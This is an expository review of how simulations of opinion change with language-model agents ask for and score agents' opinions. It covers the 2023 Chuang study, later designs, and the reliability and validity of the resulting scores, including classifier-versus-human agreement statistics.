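# Measuring the stated opinions of language-model agents: how simulations ask, and how reliable the answers are

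## What it means to measure an agent's opinion

Simulations of opinion change are computer experiments on how members of a group influence one another's views. In a recent form, large language models (the kind of program behind chatbots) play the members, who exchange messages and answer questions about their opinions. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) built an early example in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*. One of their simulated participants is Emily Adams, a community organizer who starts with a strongly negative opinion of the theory that global warming is a government conspiracy. The program shows her a tweet from a stranger, a doctor who values evidence, and asks for her honest belief about the theory. She replies with a long paragraph of reasoning, which concludes that global warming is not a government conspiracy. The study then scores her reply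 as -2 on a five-point scale, which runs from -2 for a strongly negative opinion of the theory to +2 for a strongly positive one.

Other replies fit the scale less well. In one that the study lists under +2, the agent affirms a strong belief in the scientific consensus on climate change, then says a few sentences later that it believes global warming is a government conspiracy after all. The +2 records only the later statement. A single run of the simulation produces 100 such numbers, and all conclusions about the group are based on them.

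### From language model to agent

A language model continues a text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step it computes a score z for every token it could write next, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. This is called sampling. The number τ is the temperature, which the researcher can often set. Suppose the model is about to write a rating, and "-2", "-1" and "0" have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent. At 0.7, the setting Chuang and colleagues used for their agents, they are about 77, 18 and 4 percent. Near zero, almost all the probability is on "-2". At exactly zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the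 output is, according to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), at least theoretically deterministic.

In practice, repeated runs at temperature 0 can still produce different answers. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one large model at temperature 0 gave 80 different texts. The variation came from how the hardware groups requests, and it disappeared once the engineers removed that dependence. Many current models do not offer the setting at all. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) counted 33 such models among 205, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward. Even at temperature 0, the rating a model writes may not be the one to which it assigns the highest probability. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared the two and found that Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95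 to 99 percent of items, but OLMo did so for as few as 58 percent on some questions. Part of the reason is that a number can take several tokens, and the most likely first token may not begin the most likely number.

A researcher turns a model into an agent by adding text. Chuang and colleagues begin with a persona, a short profile listing a name, age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, political leaning and initial belief, and instruct the model to play this person. The agent's memory is also text. After each step, the program appends either the tweet the agent just wrote or the tweet it received and the reasons it gave in reply. In a second version, the model keeps rewriting a short summary of its experience instead. The persona, memory and current question make up the context, which is all the text the model receives when it answers. A single model can therefore play ten agents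 in one simulation by being called with ten different contexts.

### Why simulations need numbers

The study of opinion change is older than language models, and it grew up with numerical opinions. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, define an opinion as a subjective view shaped by perception and judgment, and write xᵢ(t) for the opinion of individual i at time t. In the classical models a formula moves this number. The DeGroot model replaces each opinion by a weighted average of everyone's:

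xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

An agent at -2 that gives three quarters of the weight to its own view and one quarter to a neighbour at +1 moves to -1.25. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a permanent pull towards each agent's initial opinion, and agents in bounded-confidence models ignore opinions too far from their own.

Researchers usually summarize the results of such models with group statistics, and most do the same with language-model agents. Chuang and colleagues use bias (B), the mean of the agents' recorded opinions at the end of a run, and diversity (D), the standard deviation of those opinions. Their ten agents usually start with two at each point of the scale, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. After 100 steps of discussing false claims, B averaged -1.33 and D averaged 0.60 over 15 topics. The agents had moved towards rejecting the claims, and their opinions had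 become more alike.

Once opinions are scored as numbers, researchers can also test whether older formulas for opinion change fit language-model agents. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fits the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models to agents' opinion scores. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, do the same for six language models that debate subsidies for electric vehicles. Their scoring rule assumes nothing about how opinions move, because a score with averaging built in would be poor evidence that agents average.

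### The words, the number and the belief

In a DeGroot model, an agent's opinion is a number, and the model uses that number to compute the next step. In the simulation by Chuang and colleagues, the program computes a number from the agent's words and stores it in the results, but only the words go back into the agent's memory. If the scoring had given Emily Adams -1 instead of -2, only the graph would have changed, because every later tweet would still have been generated from the same text.

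It helps to distinguish the report (the wording of the agent's answer), the recorded opinion (the number stored for it), and any lasting state of the agent that might produce the report. Researchers can inspect the first two, but they disagree about the third.

On one view, an agent's lasting state is its context. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating language-model agents as ordinary agents, stresses that a language model keeps no record from one call to the next, so an earlier commitment is lost unless the program puts it back into the context. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) contrasts its own agents, which seemed to influence one another only through the current prompt, with older models, which assume internal states that persist and accumulate. But an agent's state must include the model's own leanings as well as the text. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave the same personas and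 rules to six models, and a group with an initial spread of 0.47 on a scale from -1 to +1 ended with a spread between 0.08 and 0.36, depending on the model. A researcher who wants a state that can be inspected directly has to build one. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes doing this by prescribing a belief-revision rule for each agent.

In *Calibrating the Instrument*, Degli Esposti (2026) takes the more radical view that a language model is a random generator of tokens without beliefs, feelings or inner experience. Interpretationist philosophers, by contrast, hold that a system has beliefs if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs.

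Researchers can measure a model's stated opinion without settling whether it has beliefs. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) treats a stated belief as the probability that the model picks one of two opposed statements, given a question and a context, and measures behaviour separately. That probability exists whether or not the model believes anything. In his own experiment, Degli Esposti assigned 120 personas in an invented Italian town a level of trust in the municipality from 1 to 10. The model saw only a demographic profile and a short life story written to fit that level, and then rated each persona's trust. Its ratings correlated with the hidden levels at 0.89 to 0.91 across three temperatures. The model could therefore recover an attitude from a story, and it could do so without holding any beliefs.

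Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, also set the philosophical dispute aside, but they test a stronger claim. They gave a model 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases. The requests asked it to state a probability, choose an answer on a scale, make a decision, or accept or refuse a bet. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the rest. For the most capable models, this number ranked pairs of withheld answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time; for weaker models, it did much worse. This is good evidence that an answer from a strong model can reflect something that also shapes its other answers. The finding applies only partly to simulated opinions, because Smolin and Wilder asked about matters of fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and no fact can settle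 a persona's view of electric-vehicle subsidies.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, recalls a strict requirement from measurement theory: a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing measured and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. A researcher who claims to measure how an agent answers can meet this requirement, but one who claims to measure what the agent believes must first argue that it has beliefs.

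### What an average assumes

The five answers from -2 to +2 form an ordinal scale, meaning that they have an order but no known distances between them. Starnini and colleagues trace the format to the Likert scale of survey research, which runs from "strongly disagree" through "neutral" to "strongly agree". The step from neutral to slightly positive may not equal the step from slightly to strongly positive, even though the numbers are evenly spaced.

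Taking a mean assumes that the steps between answers are equal. Suppose both agents in one group answer "slightly positive" (+1), while in another group one agent is at 0 and the other answers "strongly positive" (+2). Both groups have a mean of 1. If "strongly positive" is really twice as far from 0 as this coding assumes, it should be coded as 4, and the second group's mean becomes 2. If it is only a little beyond "slightly positive", at 1.2, the mean becomes 0.6. All three codings keep the answers in the same order, but which group comes out as more favourable depends on the coding used. Standard deviations also depend on the spacing.

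The spacing of the scale matters more for some results than for others. In one run on the global-warming conspiracy, all ten of Chuang and colleagues' agents finished at -2, and changing the distances between points would not alter that. But their agents averaged -0.96 with a weak instruction to favour their own beliefs and -0.90 with a strong one. Because the two groups had different spreads, a modest change in the distances could reverse the order of these means. A single scale also reduces an opinion with several sides to one number, a limitation that Chuang and colleagues acknowledge.

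### Reliability and validity

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, splits each recorded score X into two parts:

X = T + E

Here T is the true score and E the error. "True" has a narrow meaning: T is the average that the same procedure would give over endless repetitions, and it may be wrong about everything else. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variances add up, var(X) = var(T) + var(E), and reliability is the share of the observed variance that does not come from error:

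reliability = var(T) / var(X)

If the true scores of ten agents are spread evenly across the five points, their variance is 2. With an error variance of 0.5, reliability is 2/2.5, or 0.8. If discussion then brings the agents closer together, so that the variance of their true scores drops to 0.1, reliability falls to 0.1/0.6, about 0.17, even though the scoring is just as precise. Simulated groups often converge, so reliability measured at the first step can't be assumed to hold at the last. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a real example of the same problem. A common reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for a language model's verdicts on a set of answers and 0.5231 for reference verdicts with no grading error, so it reflected the set of answers and showed almost nothing about the grader.

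Validity is how well a score measures what the researcher wants to measure. Unreliability limits validity because, as Lin explains, the correlation between a measure and any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. A reliability of 0.40, for example, caps the correlation at about 0.63.

Researchers look for measurement error with four kinds of comparison. Agreement between raters shows whether different readers, human or machine, give the same report the same number. Agreement between wordings shows whether the number stays the same when the question is rephrased without changing its meaning. Agreement between items shows whether answers to several questions about one opinion are consistent. Agreement between occasions shows whether the same agent gives the same answer when asked the same question again. A language model's answers can vary between occasions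 because of random sampling, rounding in the hardware and unannounced model updates, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that this last comparison is still needed at temperature 0.

Temperature 0 makes answers highly repeatable, which can be mistaken for quality. Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas in which Oh and Demberg changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the models' preferences reversed. A model can thus give one answer every time to the first version and the opposite answer every time to the second, so repeating either version alone would not reveal the inconsistency.

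Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, measured both kinds of stability in eight models. Lee requested temperature 0 throughout, although GPT-5 Nano belongs to a family that rejects the setting. Each question forced a choice between two values, such as security and universalism. After three to four weeks, the models repeated 91.7 to 98.6 percent of their choices. Lee also posed each dilemma in five variants with the same structure, and all five choices agreed in only 57.4 to 69.2 percent of cases. Five-way agreement is a harder test than agreement between two answers, but this doesn't fully explain the lower figures. If the variants differed only by the noise seen on retesting, all five choices should have matched in at least 80 percent of cases, even for the least repeatable model. However, the model wrote a new story for each variant, so differences between the stories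 may have been the reason for some of the changed choices.

Reversing a question is a stricter test than rephrasing it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measured how far 16 models lean towards yes or no when asked whether an action is wise. Under each of five rephrasings that did not reverse the question, at least 15 models leaned in the same direction as before. Under three reversed wordings, only seven models kept the same direction every time, and four switched every time.

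A model can also become steadier in one respect without becoming steadier in another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model reversed its verdict when the options were swapped in 14.3 percent of cases before it was trained on moral argument and in 6.6 percent afterward. Its acceptance of the user's way of framing a problem rose from 5.2 to 7.5 percent over the same training.

A highly repeatable number may also measure nothing of interest. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) asked 43 model versions for a random integer from 1 to 10. Of these, 38 returned 7 most often, and on average a version's most common number made up 94 percent of its answers. An agent's steady "+1" could be a similar habit. To rule that out, a researcher has to compare the number with separate evidence, such as the agent's behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior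 Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) made this comparison and found a gap between models' questionnaire scores and what the models did, even though the scores correlated at 0.965 or more from one run to the next.

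## How simulations ask for an opinion and turn it into a number

Producing Emily Adams's score of -2 took three calls to a language model: one to write the tweet she saw, one to write her reply, and one to score the reply. Chuang and colleagues released this procedure in 2023 and published it in conference proceedings in 2024. Later researchers have kept some parts and replaced others. Their designs differ in who picks the number, whether the agent reasons before answering, whether it later sees its own answer, and how many questions it answers.

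### One step of the 2023 simulation

Chuang and colleagues describe the initial belief of each of their ten personas in words, such as "Slightly Negative opinion about XYZ". Every prompt calls the claim "Theory XYZ", which keeps the wording similar across all 15 topics. The instructions describe the person as someone who has been interacting with strangers on Twitter and may change or keep their belief. To keep agents from inventing outside evidence, the instructions also place the person alone in a room with limited internet access, unable to look anything up or ask anyone else. Three annotators found invented material in 6 of 40 tweets and replies produced without this restriction, including a reference to a "fascinating article" that did not exist. There was no invented material when the restriction was in place.

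The simulation then runs for 100 steps. At each step, the program:

1. draws two agents at random, one to speak and one to listen;
2. asks the speaker for a tweet that reflects its honest belief about the theory;
3. shows the tweet to the listener and asks for its "current honest belief" about the theory;
4. sends the listener's reply to a separate model, which returns a whole number from -2 to +2;
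5. updates the memories of both agents.

The question to the listener ends with an instruction to think step by step, followed by the opening words of the answer, "As {name}, I", with the agent's name filled in. This opening leads the model to write in the first person and in character. The answer format has only a field for reasoning, so the agent never chooses a number and does not have to end with a clear position. The scoring model has to find the opinion in the reasoning.

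That opinion classifier is FLAN-T5-XXL, an older open model from Google. Its prompt contains the reply, the claim, and the five scale values with their verbal labels, but not the persona, the tweet or the agent's earlier replies. Chuang and colleagues report that, in a random sample, its values were more reliable than the agents' ratings of their own beliefs. They give no figures for this comparison, but they did find 84 percent agreement between the classifier and human readers.

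The program gives only the listener a new number and carries every other agent's last value forward. Each agent listens about ten times per run, and at the end about one agent in ten has a value that is at least 20 steps old. This does little harm, because an agent that hasn't listened has heard nothing new, and only its own tweets could have changed its position.

The value at step 0 is a bigger problem. The researchers assigned it to match the belief in the persona, without having a model score anything. An agent's first recorded change is therefore the difference between an assigned number and a measured one. If the model does not fully adopt its persona, the graph will show a change of opinion even when the tweet had no influence. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, measured their agents'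 opinions before any discussion began and found that some already deviated from the opinions they were supposed to hold.

### An invented report, from persona to memory

This example is invented but uses the prompts and scale of the 2023 study. Ruth Keller is a 52-year-old school librarian. The topic is the theory that US astronauts never landed on the Moon. Her persona includes a slightly positive opinion of the theory, so the program records +1 at step 0.

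At step 14, the program draws Ruth as the listener. The speaker has tweeted: "My dad worked at a tracking station in 1969. He heard the signals coming from the Moon. Theory XYZ can't explain that." The program shows Ruth the tweet and asks for her current honest belief. The model continues the text "As Ruth Keller, I" with: "have wondered about the Moon landings for years, and I started with a slightly positive opinion about XYZ. But this stranger's father heard the signals himself, and thousands of people would have had to keep the secret. I still have questions about some of the photographs. On balance, I now doubt the theory."

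The classifier returns -1. A careful human reader might have chosen 0, since Ruth keeps some of her suspicions. In the results, her score drops two points in a single step.

Next, the program adds the tweet and the full report to Ruth's memory, but not the -1. It labels the report as her "thought and honest belief" after seeing the tweet. When the program later draws Ruth as a speaker, the language model receives her persona, which still lists a slightly positive initial belief, and the report in which she doubts the theory, and has to write a tweet that fits both. The persona stays in the context for the whole run, so it can act like the permanent pull towards the initial opinion in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

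In the version of the simulation that summarizes memory, the summary can lose details. If it leaves out the photographs, Ruth will be more certain at the next step than she was in her report, even though nobody has said anything to her.

Ruth's report also contains a label, copied from her persona, that could mislead the classifier because it corresponds to +1 while the report's conclusion points the other way. The study uses the same five labels to describe initial beliefs and to define the scale, and agents tend to repeat them. In the samples that Chuang and colleagues print, an agent scored 0 ends by relying on its "initial neutral opinion", and one scored -1 maintains its "slightly negative opinion". Such reports are easy to score because the classifier only has to match a phrase, but the score may show little more than that the agent copied a line from its persona.

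### Later ways of getting a number

Some researchers skip the question and score what the agents post. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, five agents spend 20 rounds discussing "What kind of person is Noah?", a deliberately fictional topic. Each round, they write messages of under 100 words, and Twitter-RoBERTa, a model trained on tweets, scores how positive or negative the messages sound. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, compare each post with two reference texts, one for the claim and one against it. A language model turns all three into vectors, and the opinion is the difference between two similarities:

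z = sim(post, text for) − sim(post, text against)

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is higher for texts that the model represents as more alike. A post with similarities of 0.62 and 0.35 would get a score of 0.27. Only an agent's last post in each time step counts, and an agent that posts nothing keeps its previous value.

Other researchers ask the agent for a rating. Brockers and colleagues let two agents argue for five rounds over statements such as "Pizza is better than sushi". After each step they ask both agents how far they agree, from -2 to +2. Instead of recording one sampled answer, they take the probability p(v) that the model assigns to each answer v and compute the expected value:

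x = Σᵥ v · p(v)

Suppose Ruth's model assigns probabilities of 10, 45, 25, 15 and 5 percent to the answers -2, -1, 0, +1 and +2. The most likely answer is -1, but the expected value is -0.4. Brockers and colleagues also record the entropy of the distribution, which is zero when all the probability is on one answer and highest when all five are equally likely. Entropy helped predict how much an agent's next change of opinion would vary.

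Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues use a questionnaire. In each round, all ten agents write a statement and then rate six claims about electric-vehicle subsidies from 1 to 7. Three claims favour subsidies, for example that charging stations won't be built fast enough without government money. The other three oppose them, for example that the market should decide how quickly electric cars replace petrol cars. A formula combines the six ratings into one score from -1 to +1.

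*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), by several of the researchers behind the 2023 simulation, compares agents with people. The researchers put 2,788 participants into groups of four, and each group discussed one of 107 statements. Before and after three rounds of tweets and chats, the participants privately rated their agreement with the statement on a six-point scale and justified their rating in writing. Each agent plays one participant. It starts with that person's demographic profile, first rating, justification and first tweet, and at the end it must pick one of the six answers "without any additional text". A separate model, GPT-5 mini, scores the public tweets on the same scale.

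Two other designs let the agent rate itself. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) accept only "Yes" or "No". Their prompt repeats the agent's previous answer, lists the percentages of its peers who agreed and disagreed, and forbids explanation. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulate 50,000 group discussions in which agents exchange five-point ratings with brief explanations.

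Another approach updates each agent's opinion by a rule instead of measuring it. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) assigns each of 100 agents a position from 0 to 6 on whether the ship of Theseus remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Two agents debate, and one of them replies to the other's argument with a single word. The program then moves that agent one point towards the other's position if it replied ACCEPT, one point away if it replied REJECT, and not at all if it replied IGNORE.

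| Study | Recorded opinion | Who assigns the number | Reasoning before the number | What returns to memory | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues, 2023 | -2 to +2 | Separate classifier | Yes, and it forms the whole report | The report, without the number | One |
| *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* | Sentiment score | Sentiment classifier | Not requested | The post, without the score | No question |
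| Probine and colleagues | Difference in text similarity | Formula applied to the post | A justification precedes each post | Recent justifications, without the score | No question |
| Brockers and colleagues | Expected value from -2 to +2 | Formula applied to the agent's answer probabilities | Only in the preceding discussion | Nothing from the query | One, also asked in negated form |
| Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues | -1 to +1 | Agent rates, formula combines | A statement earlier in the round | The agent's recent opinions | Six |
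| Chuang and colleagues, *DEBATE* | Six-point private rating | Agent | No text allowed with the final rating | Initial rating only | One |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | Yes or no | Agent | No text allowed | The previous answer | One |
| Grisold and Schneider | Five-point rating | Agent | A brief explanation accompanies the rating | Rating and explanation, in the partner's memory | One |
| Cau and colleagues | 0 to 6 | Fixed rule | No, the verdict precedes the argument | The new position, in words | One |

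Later studies still use parts of the 2023 design. Grisold and Schneider say their set-up follows it. They keep the repeated exchanges between pairs and the written memory, but their agents rate their own opinions. In *DEBATE*, Chuang and colleagues keep the tweets, the solitary room and a separate model that scores public text. Probine and colleagues also have agents write out their reasons and score that text by machine. None of these studies combines the original's three central features: a direct question about belief, an answer consisting of reasoning, and a classifier that turns the answer into a number.

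The original language models have long been superseded. Chuang and colleagues ran most of their simulations on GPT-3.5. They tested GPT-4 only on the five science topics, which cost about 500 dollars. They tested Vicuna-33B only with summarized memories, because longer ones did not fit on their hardware. By November 2026, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues were testing GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The 2023 remark that agents rate themselves less reliably than a classifier does was based on the earlier generation and may not hold for current models. Some recent studies still use older models, however. Probine and colleagues include Llama 3.1 8B, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert work mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

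### Who assigns the number

A separate classifier adds a second source of error, because it might assign the wrong number even if Ruth's words express her position well. But researchers can reread her report, score it again with a better model, or give it to human coders, which they can't do with a bare self-rating because it leaves no text to check.

Sentiment analysis can miss the opinion altogether because it scores tone. For example, the invented post "It's a disgrace that children still breathe exhaust fumes while ministers haggle over subsidies" has a negative tone, but its writer wants subsidies. Tone and opinion mostly coincide when the question is what kind of person Noah is, since someone who thinks well of him will write warmly about him. Even if sentiment scores work for that question, they may not work for a policy debate.

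The similarity formula of Probine and colleagues comes closer to measuring opinion, because it uses a model trained to represent the stance of a text. Its scores still depend on the two reference texts. A post that resembles both equally scores 0, whether its author is neutral, sees merit in both sides or has changed the subject.

When agents rate their own opinions, no reader can misinterpret them. However, the model generates the rating separately from the words, so the two may disagree. An agent may also return one number too often, like the models that keep returning 7 when asked for a random integer. The expected value used by Brockers and colleagues reduces the randomness of sampling, but it may not match any likely answer. If a model is equally likely to answer -2 and +2, the expected value is 0, the same as for a model that always answers 0. The entropy distinguishes these two cases,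 so studies should report it along with the mean.

A fixed rule distorts the size and sometimes the direction of a change in opinion. On the scale of Cau and colleagues, Ruth would start at 4, one point above neutral. If she accepted an argument from an opponent at 0, the program would move her to 3, so her recorded opinion would be neutral even though she says she doubts the theory. The rule for rejection can move an agent in the wrong direction. If an agent at 5 rejects an argument from an agent at 6 as exaggerated, the program moves it away from 6, to 4, which weakens a position the agent wanted to keep. Cau and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a version without this backfire rule.

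Their prompt could also be misunderstood because it defines the third option, IGNORE, in two ways. The list of options says to ignore "your original opinion", while the reply format says to ignore the other's stance. The program treats IGNORE as no change, so an agent that followed the list literally and discarded its old opinion would still keep the same number.

### Where the reasoning goes

A language model writes from left to right, so only text that comes before an answer can influence it. In the 2023 simulation, the agent gives its reasons first, and the classifier sees only those reasons, so readers can check what the number is based on. The number is also closely tied to the latest tweet, because the prompt asks for an opinion "after reading the other person's tweet". Several of the printed samples begin by retelling the tweet and considering what it has in common with the agent's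 own views. These answers may exaggerate how much the tweet mattered. If Ruth had answered the same question without first reading a tweet, she might have talked about the photographs.

Cau and colleagues reverse the order. Their agents write that they accept or reject a stance "because" of some argument, so the verdict comes first. The argument can't have contributed to the verdict unless the model worked it out beforehand, and is better read as a defence of a choice already made.

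An answer given without reasoning takes little compute and is easy to score, but it may reflect the form of the prompt. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's simulation, agents see only percentages, not their peers' arguments, and answer in one word. Gemini 1.5 Flash usually changed its answer only when more than 70 percent of peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o mini could change its answer when only a minority did. These thresholds describe how the models respond to reported percentages, but not how they would respond to a discussion.

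Instructions about how an agent should reason can also change its score. Probine and colleagues have each agent write a short justification before every post and encourage it to find new reasons, examples or claims rather than repeat old ones, which keeps the posts varied. But an agent with a stable opinion will use its most direct arguments first, so its later posts may resemble the reference texts less. The score would then drift towards 0 even though the agent's opinion had not changed.

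Forbidding explanations no longer guarantees an answer without reasoning, because many recent models can reason before answering without showing that reasoning in the final answer. In *DEBATE*, Chuang and colleagues allow no text besides the final rating, but they run GPT-5 mini, one of the seven models they evaluate, at a medium reasoning setting. Brockers and colleagues chose a version of Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. Two studies can therefore use almost the same question and still differ in how much the model reasons before it answers.

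### What happens to the answer afterwards

People who have stated an opinion may try to stay consistent with it, and an agent may do the same when its earlier answers are in its context. By the end of a run in the 2023 simulation, an agent with a full memory has about ten of its own reports in its context, each labelled as its honest belief. If the researchers had asked half as often, the agents would have had different memories and might have ended up with different opinions.

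Brockers and colleagues avoid this with a side query. They ask for a rating, then remove both the question and the answer from the agent's context before the discussion continues. The agent can still see the arguments it has made. In *DEBATE*, Chuang and colleagues ask for the private rating after the last exchange, when it can no longer affect the discussion. This leaves only two private ratings per agent, a starting value copied from a person and a final one, with none from in between.

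The other designs feed an agent's earlier answers back to it on purpose. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert remind the agent of its last answer in every prompt. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues resubmit the agent's recent opinions and tell it how to treat them, with instructions ranging from holding them firmly to being open to persuasion. The stability of an agent's opinions in these studies depends partly on such reminders, so it can't be attributed to the language model alone.

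It also matters what the program passes back to the agents. In the 2023 simulation, a scoring error affects only the results. In the design of Cau and colleagues, the program turns the new position back into a phrase, which the agent receives as its opinion in the next debate, so misreading one verdict changes what the agent argues from then on. Grisold and Schneider pass each rating to the conversation partner, who can react to it as well as to the explanation. Their agents remember only the last four interactions, which limits how long a single rating can have an effect.

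### One question or several

A single question measures an opinion on one sentence, which may contain more than one claim. In the 2023 study, the sceptical version of the global-warming topic combines the claims that warming is a government conspiracy and that it isn't real. An agent might believe that the climate is warming and that governments exaggerate it for their own purposes. The scale can't represent this combination, so the score is positive if the classifier counts the suspicion and negative if it counts the science.

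The six claims used by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues separate some of these parts. An agent can agree that subsidies cut emissions and also that they mainly benefit wealthy buyers. Because half of the claims oppose subsidies, an agent that agrees equally with all six gets a score of 0 instead of looking like a strong supporter. But a score of 0 can also mean indifference or strong views that cancel out, so researchers need to keep the six separate ratings to tell these cases apart.

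With a single question, the answer options determine which changes of opinion can be detected. The six-point scale in *DEBATE* has no neutral option, so an undecided agent has to lean one way. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how strongly an agent holds its opinion. If Ruth went from firm to slight belief in the theory, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert would record "Yes" both times. A further change of the same size could turn the answer into "No", making a gradual loss of confidence look like a sudden conversion. Repeating the question many times would reveal some of the missing detail, because the share of "Yes" answers could fall before the most common answer changed.

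## Checks of the recorded score against human readers

The classifier scored Ruth Keller's invented report as -1, but a careful reader might have chosen 0. To measure how often this happens, researchers give the same reports to people and to the scoring model and compare the scores. Chuang and colleagues published their comparison in enough detail for others to recalculate it.

### The 2023 comparison

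The researchers drew 100 reports at random, and three of them scored each report from -2 to +2 without seeing the classifier's values. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. The researchers compared the classifier's scores with the majority vote of the three human scorers and reported 84 percent agreement.

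| Classifier's score | Coders: +2 | Coders: +1 | Coders: 0 | Coders: -1 | Coders: -2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| +1 | 2 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| -1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 26 | 1 | 32 |
| -2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 18 | 21 | 13 | 31 | 17 | 100 |

The diagonal, where both scores match, adds up to 83 rather than 84. With 100 reports, an observed agreement rate of 83 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 74 to 89 percent.

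Some of this agreement would occur by luck. The classifier gave +2 to 19 percent of the reports and the coders to 18 percent, so random scoring at these frequencies would produce a shared +2 in 0.19 × 0.18, or 3.4 percent, of cases. Adding the same product for the other four scores gives a chance agreement pₑ of 0.219. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the classifier covers:

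κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.83 − 0.219) / (1 − 0.219) ≈ 0.78

This version of kappa treats a confusion of +1 with +2 as no better than a confusion of -2 with +2. Weighted kappa takes the size of each error into account, often by squaring the distance. Of the 17 misses, 14 are one step apart and count 1 each, and 3 are two steps apart and count 4 each. The total is 26, or 0.26 per report, whereas random pairing would give 3.88:

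weighted κ = 1 − 0.26 / 3.88 ≈ 0.93

In the three larger misses, the classifier scored two reports as -1 when the coders had placed them at +1, and one as +1 when the coders had placed it at -1. A researcher who only counts supporters and opponents of a theory would count these agents on the wrong side.

The weighted kappa is high partly because the sample covers the whole scale. It is only about 0.71 among the 48 reports that the coders placed at -1 or -2. These reports are closer to those at the end of a run, when most agents reject a false claim and the classifier has to separate slight from strong rejection.

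Alpha also has versions that ignore or weight the distance between scores, and Chuang and colleagues don't state which one they used. The coders agreed with one another about as well as the classifier agreed with their majority if alpha ignored distances, but less well if it squared them. The second result is possible because the majority score of three coders varies less than the score of a single coder. Chuang and colleagues also don't explain what they did when three coders chose three different scores. All the coders were authors who knew the purpose of the study, so outside readers would have been a stricter test.

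### A possible tilt in the classifier

Chuang and colleagues used the table to answer an objection to one of their main findings, that their agents rejected false claims more firmly (average B of -1.33) than they accepted true ones (average of 0.52). A classifier that scored everything too low could produce this asymmetry, and it would have to score about 0.4 points too low on average to account for all of it.

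The table gives little support to that explanation. The classifier's score was too low in ten cases and too high in seven, with an average error of -0.04. The largest shift for any single score was -0.23, for reports the coders considered neutral, and it came from only 3 of 13 reports.

The published table is weaker evidence against a fault that affects only one of the two framings, because it combines all topics and framings. Several of the true claims contain a negation, such as the claim that humans cannot communicate with the dead, and a classifier might more easily misread agreement with a negated claim. The table also covers 100 reports, while the main experiments produced 18,000, from 180 runs of 100 steps each.

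### What misreading does to B and D

Suppose that every agent in a group writes a report that the coders would score as -2. The classifier scored one of 17 such reports as -1. If it misreads each report with probability p = 1/17, a large group in perfect agreement would still have a recorded spread:

D = √(p(1 − p)) = √(1/17 × 16/17) ≈ 0.24

The simulated groups have only ten agents, so the result varies from run to run. In about 55 percent of such groups, the classifier would read all ten reports correctly and D would be 0. In about a third, it would misread one report and D would be 0.30. The average over many groups would be 0.15. The same reasoning gives these values for groups that agree on other scores:

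| Score the coders would give every report | Reports in the sample | Expected B | D in a very large group | Average D in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 17 | -1.94 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| -1 | 31 | -0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 13 | -0.23 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| +1 | 21 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| +2 | 18 | 1.89 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

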